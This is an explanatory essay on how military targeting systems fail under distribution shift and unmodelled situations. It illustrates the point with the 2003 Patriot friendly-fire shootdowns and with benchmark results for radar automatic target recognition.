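# Why targeting systems fail in situations they were not built or trained for, and how such failures are tested

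## Distribution shift and unmodelled situations in targeting

A targeting system is the hardware and software that armed forces use to detect, classify, recommend or attack military targets. Some fire on their own once a crew has switched them on, while others only give an officer a list of possible targets. All of them rely on rules or example data that people prepared in advance, and war keeps producing situations that those rules or data do not fit. Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from the data on which engineers built or tested it. An unmodelled situation is a more extreme mismatch, in which the system cannot represent something that matters because it has no category, rule or input for it.

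Weapons could choose their own targets long before machine learning was used in targeting. The Aegis naval combat system, the Patriot air-defence system and the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, can all attack under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot, according to an April 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found machine learning in targeting only in experimental research. By 2026, automatic target recognition had become routine on drones in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. By then the Pentagon had also given permanent programme status to the Maven Smart System, which uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage.

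### From sensor data to a target label

An air-defence radar receives echoes from an object, and software joins successive echoes into a track with a position, speed, altitude and heading. A rule-based system compares these numbers with thresholds that people set. For example, it labels an object a missile if the object flies faster than one limit, descends more steeply than another and returns no friendly identification signal. If the object fails any of these conditions, the program moves on to the next rule. Programmers define both the problem and how the software solves it, which SIPRI observes takes extensive research into how the relevant part of the world works. Aegis and Patriot run on this kind of code. The same track always gets the same label, and an engineer can later find the line of code that produced it.

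To build a learned system, engineers instead collect thousands of images, people mark what each one shows, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks as often as possible. In use, the model applies the same arithmetic to a new image and produces a set of scores, say 0.91 for "tank" and 0.06 for "truck". A score above a threshold, which again somebody chose, triggers an alarm. The model relies on whatever statistical regularities separated the marked tanks from everything else, not on a written description of a tank, and these regularities may include the colour of the ground on the test range.

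Americans for Responsible Innovation treats the move from written rules to trained models as a sharp break, because engineers could at least read the logic of the older systems after an accident, while a trained model's decision rules aren't written down anywhere. The difference seems real for diagnosing failures but less clear for preventing them, because a written rule covers only what its author imagined. If a friendly aircraft meets every condition for "missile", a rule-based system will always label it one. Engineers call this a corner case, which SIPRI defines as a situation that nobody represented or planned for in the model of the world. SIPRI adds that every model carries this risk because it is a simplification. Learned systems add uncertainty about which situations will be corner cases, since nobody can tell from inspecting the model how it will respond to data unlike its training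 examples.

A model could in principle keep learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armed forces almost certainly could not carry out the testing they are obliged to do before using such a weapon, because its program might change after the test. Freezing the model avoids this problem, but the model then stays the same while the war changes. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls the resulting loss of accuracy "degradation", and gives the example of a system whose training environment resembles the battlefield less and less as the conflict goes on.

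### Where people approve or supervise

The usual scheme for describing what role, if any, a person has between the label and the attack comes from the American defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. With a human in the loop, the system stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts on its own while a supervisor watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when nobody can observe and correct the system in time. US policy classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a supervisor can override it.

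This definition specifies the person's role but not the technology. Lundgren and Wood note that it covers purely mechanical devices, even landmines, as well as the most sophisticated software. The definition of lethal autonomous weapons that a United Nations expert group agreed in 2026 largely follows it but adds loss of life as an element. Autonomy is therefore separate from machine learning. A landmine is autonomous without any machine learning, and Maven, which depends on machine learning, does not fire weapons.

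A weapon's level of autonomy can also change during use. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum and finds no universally accepted test for a fully autonomous weapon. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to hit, may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that software carries out alone. Some designers add autonomy only as a backup for when jamming cuts the radio link, a use that *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) separates from weapons that search wide areas for targets. In either case, a trial in which an operator approves every shot gives little assurance about how the same weapon will behave after it loses its link.

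Software that only recommends targets falls outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon system if a person actually selects the targets. In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons against them without further human intervention, because the lethal decision is increasingly made in that software rather than in the drone. Changes in American doctrine make this more pressing. A June 2026 Bloomberg report, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, covered new targeting guidance that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Currently, a person initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In September, American and Russian negotiators in Geneva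 got several provisions removed from a draft United Nations text, including requirements that a person verify targets identified by AI and that the weapons function predictably and safely. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* (2026) relays this from The Washington Post.

A person's ability to catch a targeting system's errors depends on having enough time and information that the system lacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that on-the-loop supervision becomes rubber-stamping in combat. It proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. It reads the research as showing that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of automated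 cars in a laboratory, so the numbers are only a rough guide for missile crews. Five seconds may also help very little if the person is looking at the same misleading track that the software got wrong.

### What the law requires a system to recognise

The law of war sets the standard for a correct label, mainly through articles of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards its core duties as customary law.

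The rule of distinction (Article 48) requires attackers to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object can become a military objective through its use, so its shape is not enough to identify it as one. For example, a lorry carrying flour is generally not a lawful target, but it becomes one if it is loaded with shells. When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one, so a targeting system needs a usable measure of doubt as well as a best guess.

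Under the duty of precaution (Article 57), those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected. A label that was right ten minutes before impact may be wrong by impact. Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or unconsciousness. A person may become hors de combat within a minute while still wearing the same uniform and lying beside the same rifle.

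The legal scholar Joshua Hughes examined target recognition by deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind modern image recognition) and concluded that armed forces could use it lawfully in some very narrow circumstances. He advised against using it in fully autonomous weapons unless engineers find a way to make the software take account of context and explain its outputs. SIPRI made a similar point in 2017, giving the example of software that could identify that a person was walking but could not determine why. Image software has improved a good deal since then, but an image often doesn't show the reason for a person's movement.

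### Four mismatches

Statisticians write X for the inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and Y for the true class, such as "target" or "non-target". *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint probability of X and Y between two settings. That joint probability equals P(X), how often each kind of input occurs, times P(Y|X), how likely each class is for a given input. It also equals P(Y), how often each class occurs, times P(X|Y), what members of a class look like. The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors stays the same.

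Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation between inputs and classes, P(Y|X), stays the same. A truck under snow is still a truck, for example, but the training data may contain no pictures like it. The model can fail on such inputs because training fitted the relation only where there were examples, and elsewhere its output is extrapolation. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's image recognition began with training data from the American years in Afghanistan and proved of little use when analysts applied it to refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of a more dangerous case, in which a targeting model mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in unfamiliar terrain.

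In prior shift, the frequency of each class, P(Y), changes, but the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), does not. For example, tanks and tractors look the same as before, but there are far fewer tanks per tractor. An army produces a prior shift when it tunes a vehicle detector on a range where half the vehicles are targets and then uses it on a motorway, where few are.

Concept shift changes the correct label for an input that itself stays the same. For example, a certain camouflage jacket may identify enemy soldiers in the first year of a war, but by the third year civilians may be wearing captured or surplus ones against the cold. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists new uniforms and new legal definitions among the causes of what it calls model drift. The uniform example covers two different problems, since a pattern nobody has seen before changes the input, while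 an old pattern on different people changes what the input means. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest of the shifts it examines for any learning method. The change happens outside the learning procedure, and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Covariate and prior shift are fairly easy to treat mathematically because one conditional probability stays fixed in each, according to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022).

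The definitions above assume that the list of classes does not change, so they describe a missing category less well. For example, software that sorts people into "combatant" and "civilian" may encounter a combatant with a chest wound who can no longer fight. It cannot assign any probability to "wounded and protected", because Y never had that value. If the software has to choose from its list, "combatant" is probably the better of the two answers, but acting on it would be unlawful.

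### The same detector at two frequencies

Prior shift deserves a calculation, because the detector in it works exactly as well as before. Let a detector find 95% of targets and wrongly flag 2% of non-targets. If p is the proportion of targets among all objects, the share of alarms that are right is 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p)). For 100,000 objects this gives:

| Proportion of targets | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
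|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |

When one object in a hundred is a target, two in three alarms are false. To make 98% of alarms correct again, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 50 non-targets to about one in 5,000. The table also assumes that this rate stays at 2% when the system moves from a range to a motorway. It might not, because the non-targets on a motorway are different objects from those on a range.

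A system that fires on its own alarms will fire at the non-targets it flags. If an officer must approve each alarm, the outcome depends largely on where that officer learned to trust the system. An officer who learned to use it on the range found that nearly every alarm was right. If the officer keeps approving alarms as readily on the motorway, 1,980 of the 2,930 objects they approve will be non-targets.

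*Shift Happens* shows how to use Bayes' theorem to adjust a model's probabilities to new class frequencies, by multiplying the odds in the score by the ratio of the new odds of a target to the old. Suppose a well-calibrated model, trained on data where half the objects were targets, gives an object a 90% chance of being a target, or odds of 9 to 1. Where one object in a hundred is a target, the odds fall to 9 to 99, and the corrected score is about 8%. The correction does not make the detector better at distinguishing targets from other objects, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also rejects some real targets.

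It also requires somebody to know the new frequency, which nobody is given in the field. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, one cannot tell prior shift from covariate shift from the data alone. The number of alarms illustrates the difficulty. In the example, alarms drop from 48,500 per 100,000 objects to 2,930 when targets become rare. They would drop to the same 2,930 if half the objects were still targets and snow had made the detector miss all but 4% of them. The count therefore fits both an enemy that has left and a sensor that has failed, so someone has to check a sample of the objects by other means.

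### Errors within a specification and omissions from it

A specification defines which inputs a system takes, which labels it can give and what happens after each label. When Maven's software failed on images of Ukraine, the correct labels were presumably available to it and the images contained enough information to choose them. That failure was an error within the specification, and more data may fix it. Prior shift also causes errors of this kind, and recalculating the score is part of the fix.

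Software trained to label people only as "combatant" or "civilian" has no separate label for a wounded soldier, and more images with the same two labels will not add one. Someone first has to decide that a third category exists and then collect examples of it. In other cases the category exists but the system lacks the input needed to recognize it. An overhead photograph taken at night may show a building's roof and walls clearly but not who comes there in the morning, so the system needs another sensor or a connection to some record of the building's use. The rules can also be incomplete. Software may correctly label a vehicle "ambulance" and still treat it as a target if nobody wrote the instruction to hold fire.

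Newly labelled images can correct some cases of concept shift but not others. If soldiers and civilians who wear the same jacket still differ in some way the camera can detect, training on such images will probably restore the system's accuracy. If they do not, more images will not help, and the information needed to tell them apart has to come from another source.

Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that autonomous systems are liable to failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", because conflict makes it so hard to collect data that match the conditions of use. In UNIDIR's announcement of the report, he calls autonomous systems unique in having failure modes that are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable. "Unique" is perhaps too strong, since hand-written rules also have corner cases, and one can list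 the kinds of mismatch in advance even if the particular instance comes as a surprise. His pessimism is easiest to share for omissions from a system's list of labels, because an ordinary test may not detect them. Testers score the system against the same list its designers used, so if the test data mark a wounded man as a combatant, a system that labels him a combatant is scored as correct.

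## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army crews with Patriot air-defence batteries shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, these were the only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that phase of the war, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. Hawley worked at the Army Research Laboratory, which reviewed the shootdowns at the request of a general alarmed by that rate.

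A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and several launchers. Patriot's task in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, which fly a high arc and fall on their targets. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

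### How the Tornado met the criteria

The main public account of the Tornado's loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began to descend, the Patriot computer compared its track with programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria included the flight profile and the lack of a reply from an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) transponder, which automatically answers coded radio challenges.

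The Tornado's descent fitted the profile of an anti-radiation missile, and its transponder did not respond. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display then showed such a missile coming directly at them. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet. The board found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.

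Programmers had written the criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. McCarthy (2013), in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, says this was likely because the Army sends Patriot units all over the world, and each must be able to recognise whatever it meets there. Suppose, for illustration, that one missile approaches at 200 metres per second and another at 900. A rule that accepts every speed from 200 to 900 will cover both missiles, but also many aircraft. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

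Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, found the classification hard to believe. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, he argued that the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre was the American HARM. It flies at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado was flying at no more than about 0.8 times that speed. Generic criteria could explain the classification if they also covered much slower missiles. Postol also inferred from the British summary that the battery's data recorder had not been running. If so, nobody could be certain that the crew had properly interrogated the Tornado. The summary lists the aircraft's recorder, the wreckage and witness statements among the board's evidence, but no recording from the battery, so the account of what happened inside the van probably depends more on testimony than on data.

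### What the crew could check

The board says the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley says less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but neither source explains the difference. The board's figure is about twelve times the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee before an autonomous lethal attack. More time would still have helped in one respect, because the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

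The crew had very little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider air picture, and the board thought a better view would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. No one had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy observes that the battery was therefore relying on a single source of identification, the encrypted Mode 4 signal, when that signal failed.

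The missing Mode 4 reply was also one of the reasons the computer labeled the aircraft a missile. A crew member who saw the label and then looked for an IFF reply was checking the computer's conclusion against evidence it had already used. The person who approved the attack had almost no independent information with which to correct the label.

The Tornado's crew did not know about the fault either. Ground staff had checked the transponder before engine start, and a British air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no problem. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge at any point in the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying home with a failed transponder, but a crew could use them only if they knew it had failed.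 The crew instead followed the published speeds and heights for their approach, which planners had set without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala, south of Baghdad, at a time when more than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq every day. In his last e-mail home, White had named American Patriots as one of his main worries, according to UPI (2003). US Central Command, which ran the war, found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworded version of a news report, adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but it gives no details and is weak evidence.

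It is less clear how the software reached its classification here. A fighter does not normally fly anything like a ballistic arc, so broad criteria alone seem unlikely to explain the error. It may have started earlier, when software joined radar echoes into a track. If the software joins echoes from two different objects, the calculated speed and path may match neither, and even a well-written rule can give the wrong label. Hawley lists dropped and wrongly correlated tracks among the conditions that led to friendly fire in 2003, though he does not say that they caused White's death. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

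Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was travelling with a Patriot unit, saw similar errors on its screens. In an account quoted by The Register, he described friendly aircraft that appeared as ballistic missiles, and other "missiles" that did not exist. Once, a technician from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, ran into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. The system corrected only some of these errors. If Riggs is right, the two shootdowns were the worst results of a recurring fault. The agreement between two batteries and a command centre would also be weaker confirmation than it sounds, because posts that share data or run the same software can make the same mistake.

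### Why nine successes revealed so little

Patriot did well at its main task of intercepting missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful, based on evidence from other sensors, and the ninth probably successful. None of those nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews also held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of their predicted landing points, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

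US units fired ten times at objects labelled as ballistic missiles, and nine of those labels were correct. These nine successes show that the software could recognise a missile, but not how often it would mistake an aircraft for one. Broad criteria even help with recognising missiles, since they make it less likely that a real one will be missed. The successes also provide no evidence about the rule for anti-radiation missiles, which misclassified the Tornado. The Tornado was the only object with that label that US units fired at.

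The number of flights shows how easily a rare error could stay hidden. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and American and allied forces deployed about 60 Patriot fire units. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft, and two shootdowns would be less than one per million. The Defense Science Board warned that with so many flights, even very unlikely failures could kill friendly aircrew. It put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1, whereas Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack.

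This ratio changes the meaning of a silent transponder. Suppose, for illustration, that enemy missiles never answer an IFF challenge and that one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer because of a fault. If missiles and friendly aircraft are equally common, about 99% of silent objects are missiles. If there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for each missile, 40 of those aircraft are silent, and only about 2% of silent objects are missiles. The system then has to use the flight profile to tell the missile from the 40 aircraft, and criteria that cover missiles from all over the world are badly suited to that.

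The Tornado's case is thus a prior shift (a change in how often each class occurs) made worse by an overly broad rule. The computer could apply its instructions correctly and still produce a label that was very probably wrong in that airspace. The British board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, so a working transponder normally hid the problem. An aircraft with a working transponder could presumably fly a missile-like approach many times without anyone noticing.

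Tighter criteria, written only for known Iraqi weapons, might have missed a missile that intelligence officers did not know Iraq had, and the Patriot crew might have died. The board evidently thought this risk worth taking. Its case seems strong, since there were many friendly aircraft in the air and few attacks.

### Rules, transponders, training and trust

US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense". The British board also blamed the transponder, but as one of eight groups of contributory factors. In a written statement issued with the summary, the defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to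 blame (Caplin, 2004).

The transponder fault was clearly necessary for the Tornado's loss, given the board's finding about Mode 4, but it is an incomplete explanation because equipment can be expected to fail. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 performed very poorly throughout the war and that many training exercises had already shown this. A rule that treats silence as a sign of an enemy works only if friendly transponders nearly always work, and the Army had reason to know that they did not. Loading the Mode 1 codes might have helped, but a power failure in the Tornado could have silenced that signal as well. A transponder fault also may not explain the loss of the F/A-18, since neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board reports one on that aircraft.

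The rules explain more of the Tornado shootdown than of the F/A-18 shootdown. If the software's criteria had been limited to known Iraqi weapons, it might well not have labelled the Tornado a missile, even with a dead transponder. The rules of engagement could also have required stronger evidence before a crew fired in self-defence, but the board found that they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once the software had labelled it a missile. If faulty tracks caused the F/A-18 shootdown, better criteria might have made no difference.

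The British board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but their instruction had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The US Army's board, which Hawley quotes, criticised "rote drills" and concluded that the Army should not give so deadly a system to crews with such limited training. Army evaluations tested the same drills, so crews could pass the evaluations and believe they were ready for combat. Inexperienced soldiers also tended to hold key positions in the control vans.

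In his review, Hawley puts more weight on automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its performance warrants. Major General Michael Vane, who requested the review, had complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues studied the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, and watched crews train. They inferred the bias but did not measure it, because they ran no experiment that gave crews false labels and counted how many the crews accepted. The bias is also hard to separate from obedience, because Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar also has a reason not to wait.

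Deference probably mattered in the Tornado's case, since a crew that hesitated would probably have seen the label change. But a crew can shoot down its own side without a false missile label. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. Its IFF system had malfunctioned, and operators who had just come on shift did not know. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reported that the faults had been recurring for weeks. According to The Washington Times (2025), the jets appeared on the operators' screens only as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly. The automation contributed by failing to identify the jets, but it was a person who wrongly concluded that they were hostile. Investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable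 nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose.

Hawley's account of Patriot's history links the faulty classifications with the crews' trust in them. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that the software misclassified tracks. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training never included warnings about it. Developers assumed that crews would catch the remaining errors, but nobody tested whether they could, and trainers taught crews to trust the software.

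This arrangement developed over some 25 years. As engineers automated more of Patriot, operators became supervisors who were supposed to handle whatever the software could not. Designers paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were or whether a person could do them. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made its users even more confident, although later analysis sharply reduced the estimated number of hits. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they largely did what the Army had trained them to do.

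### What changed afterwards

Britain concentrated on the aircraft and the airspace, which it controlled. The board called for research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail and for closer coordination between airspace planners and those running operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should pass an IFF challenge after take-off and that the cockpit warning should work in every type of failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations by May 2004. They would have made a Tornado less likely to fly with a failed transponder, but they could not change how Patriot classified an aircraft whose transponder had failed.

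The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing more information between air-defence systems, giving operators more control and providing safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. In extracts from its classified report quoted by Hawley, the board also called for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Such training would have exercised the judgement that rote drills left out. Trainers would still have to think of the surprises themselves.

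The Army developed new Patriot software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. Hawley does not say whether it narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. A battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser, came with the software. If the idea worked, the center's larger team would take over firing decisions from the crew in the control van. The team would have a wider view of the airspace, but it had to prove it could decide fast enough to stop a ballistic missile.

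The first operational test of these changes went badly. Soldiers completed their training events in 2005 and 2006 without reaching the required performance. During the test, friendly-fire engagements and the tracking and network faults that lead to them remained far too common. Because the crews were underprepared, nobody could clearly separate the software's weaknesses from the crews'. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators well enough for the new build.

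Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support a conditional release of the software, on the promise that the problems would be fixed later. His account records some progress, including a demonstration of new training methods and plans to replace crew drills with practice in active thinking. Army procedure made changes to training harder to enforce than technical repairs. If a test exposed a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it before release, and an independent evaluator monitored the work. If the fault was in training, the evaluator could inform the commands responsible but believed it had no authority to make them act.

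## Radar target recognition outside its training conditions

The Patriot investigators had to reconstruct two errors after the fact. Researchers who study automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects and classifies targets in sensor data, can instead change one condition at a time and count the mistakes. They have done so for about thirty years with radar images of parked vehicles. The software in these experiments only classifies vehicles, so the results are relevant both to systems that recommend targets and to weapons that attack on their own, though an officer who reviews a recommendation has a chance to reject a wrong classification.

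### How radar forms an image of a vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes it collects along the way, as if one very long antenna had received them. It works at night and through cloud. The image looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but each pixel records how strongly something reflected the pulse back. Metal plates that meet at a right angle return a strong echo, while a smooth surface that faces away returns almost nothing. A tank therefore appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it.

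Both the points and the shadow depend on where the radar is. Engineers describe its position by the azimuth (the side from which it views the vehicle) and the depression angle (how steeply it points down). On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a radar shadow of length h / tan(depression angle). For a vehicle 2.5 metres high, that is 9.3 metres at 15°, 8.2 metres at 17° and 2.5 metres at 45°. The bright points also move, because different plates face the antenna. Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, compared satellite images of aircraft parked in the same slots. The images differed drastically between the satellite's northbound and southbound passes. The geometry of the pass affected a model's performance on new images more than the shape of the aircraft did.

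Crews also change a vehicle's radar image when they turn the turret, open a hatch or strap on fuel barrels. A wall or tree can block the radar pulse. The top of a tall object may be closer to the radar than its base, so its echo appears in front of the object in the image and mixes with the echo of whatever stands there. This effect is called layover. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, warned that such changes can profoundly affect a vehicle's radar signature.

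### Standard and extended operating conditions in MSTAR

That paper came from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme of the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its engineers knew that software which compares a new image with stored examples can handle only the situations those examples cover. Keydel and colleagues favoured software that would calculate, from a model of the vehicle, how a tank should look when its turret is turned or a tree half hides it. Deep neural networks, which Pulella and colleagues say were first applied to MSTAR images in 2015, again depend on examples.

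The programme's public images became the field's main test. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross report in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* that an airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories took the images in Alabama in 1995 and Florida in 1996. Most studies use ten vehicle types, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer.

The operating conditions of automatic target recognition (ATR) are the variables of target, sensor and environment. MSTAR's evaluators called test conditions "standard" if they were close to those of the training images and "extended" if they were deliberately different. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), Timothy Ross and colleagues described protocols for both in 1998. In the usual standard test, a model trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and identifies vehicles in images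 taken at 15°. This changes the length of a 2.5-metre-tall vehicle's shadow by about a metre, and deep networks get about 99% of the answers right. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes extended tests in which models also train at 17° but are tested at 30° or 45°. Other extended tests use a different version of the vehicle or add artificial noise.

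The standard test closely resembles the training conditions. Wise and colleagues list only one individual vehicle in the public data for eight of the ten types. Every test image of a T-62 tank therefore shows the same T-62 as the training images, so a model could score 99% and still fail to recognise another one. Worrell, Parker and Bryant warned that systems in use would meet variants of the vehicles they had trained on, and that signatures within a single type could vary considerably. Only the T-72 tank, with eleven individual vehicles, and the BMP-2 infantry vehicle, with three, can be used to test recognition across vehicles of the same type.

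The steep-angle tests have a different weakness. They cover only three or four target types, so random guessing would be right 25% to 33% of the time, compared with 10% in the standard test. Researchers also disagree about which extended tests to run. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 50 experimental configurations of the MSTAR data in the literature.

### ATRNet-STAR: the same methods near and far from training

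Liu, Li and their colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built a larger dataset to replace MSTAR. Drones carried the radar over 40 types of civilian car, bus, lorry and special vehicle in five scenes: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. They flew at four depression angles and recorded two radar bands (frequency ranges) and four polarisations (orientations of the transmitted and received waves). Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 includes each image in two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 distinct images.

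Liu and colleagues tested 15 methods in seven settings. Ten of the methods classify a vehicle in a small image already cropped around it, and six must find the vehicle as well as classify it; one method is in both groups. Two settings are standard, and each of the five extended settings changes one condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the ten classifiers. ConvNeXt and ViT are general-purpose image networks. SARATR-X was first trained on a large collection of radar images, and HDANet learns to separate the vehicle from the ground as well as classify it.

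| What differs between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | HDANet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: random split of all images | 96.0 | 96.4 | 89.1 | 76.4 |
| Standard: fewer training images, MSTAR vehicles added | 81.6 | 85.2 | 63.7 | 59.2 |
| Scene: open ground, then city, factory and woodland | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33.6 | 12.9 |
| Depression: 15°, then 30° to 60° | 43.1 | 39.9 | 32.9 | 30.4 |
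| Azimuth: one sixth of the circle, then the rest | 21.1 | 26.4 | 16.4 | 29.0 |
| Band: X, then Ku | 88.4 | 89.2 | 79.5 | 65.7 |
| Polarisation: one, then the other three | 83.1 | 84.6 | 63.1 | 53.6 |

SARATR-X's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 19.5% when the scene changed. In woodland it was 2.7%, about the same as random guessing among 40 types. The standard test also poorly predicted which methods would hold up. ViT ranked last of the ten classifiers on that test but first when the azimuth changed. HDANet trailed ConvNeXt by seven points on the random split but was twice as accurate in new scenes. SARATR-X came first in both standard tests but fifth of the ten in new scenes. Methods that had to locate the vehicle as well as identify it also lost most of their accuracy, although they did somewhat better in woodland.

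The high scores probably overstate how well the methods work. Shaya notes that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring azimuths are near-duplicates, and that a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. Liu and colleagues used a random split for their first standard test. The polarisation test has a similar problem because its test images show the same vehicles as the training images, in the same places and from the same directions. Its mild losses may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a sensor change in a new area.

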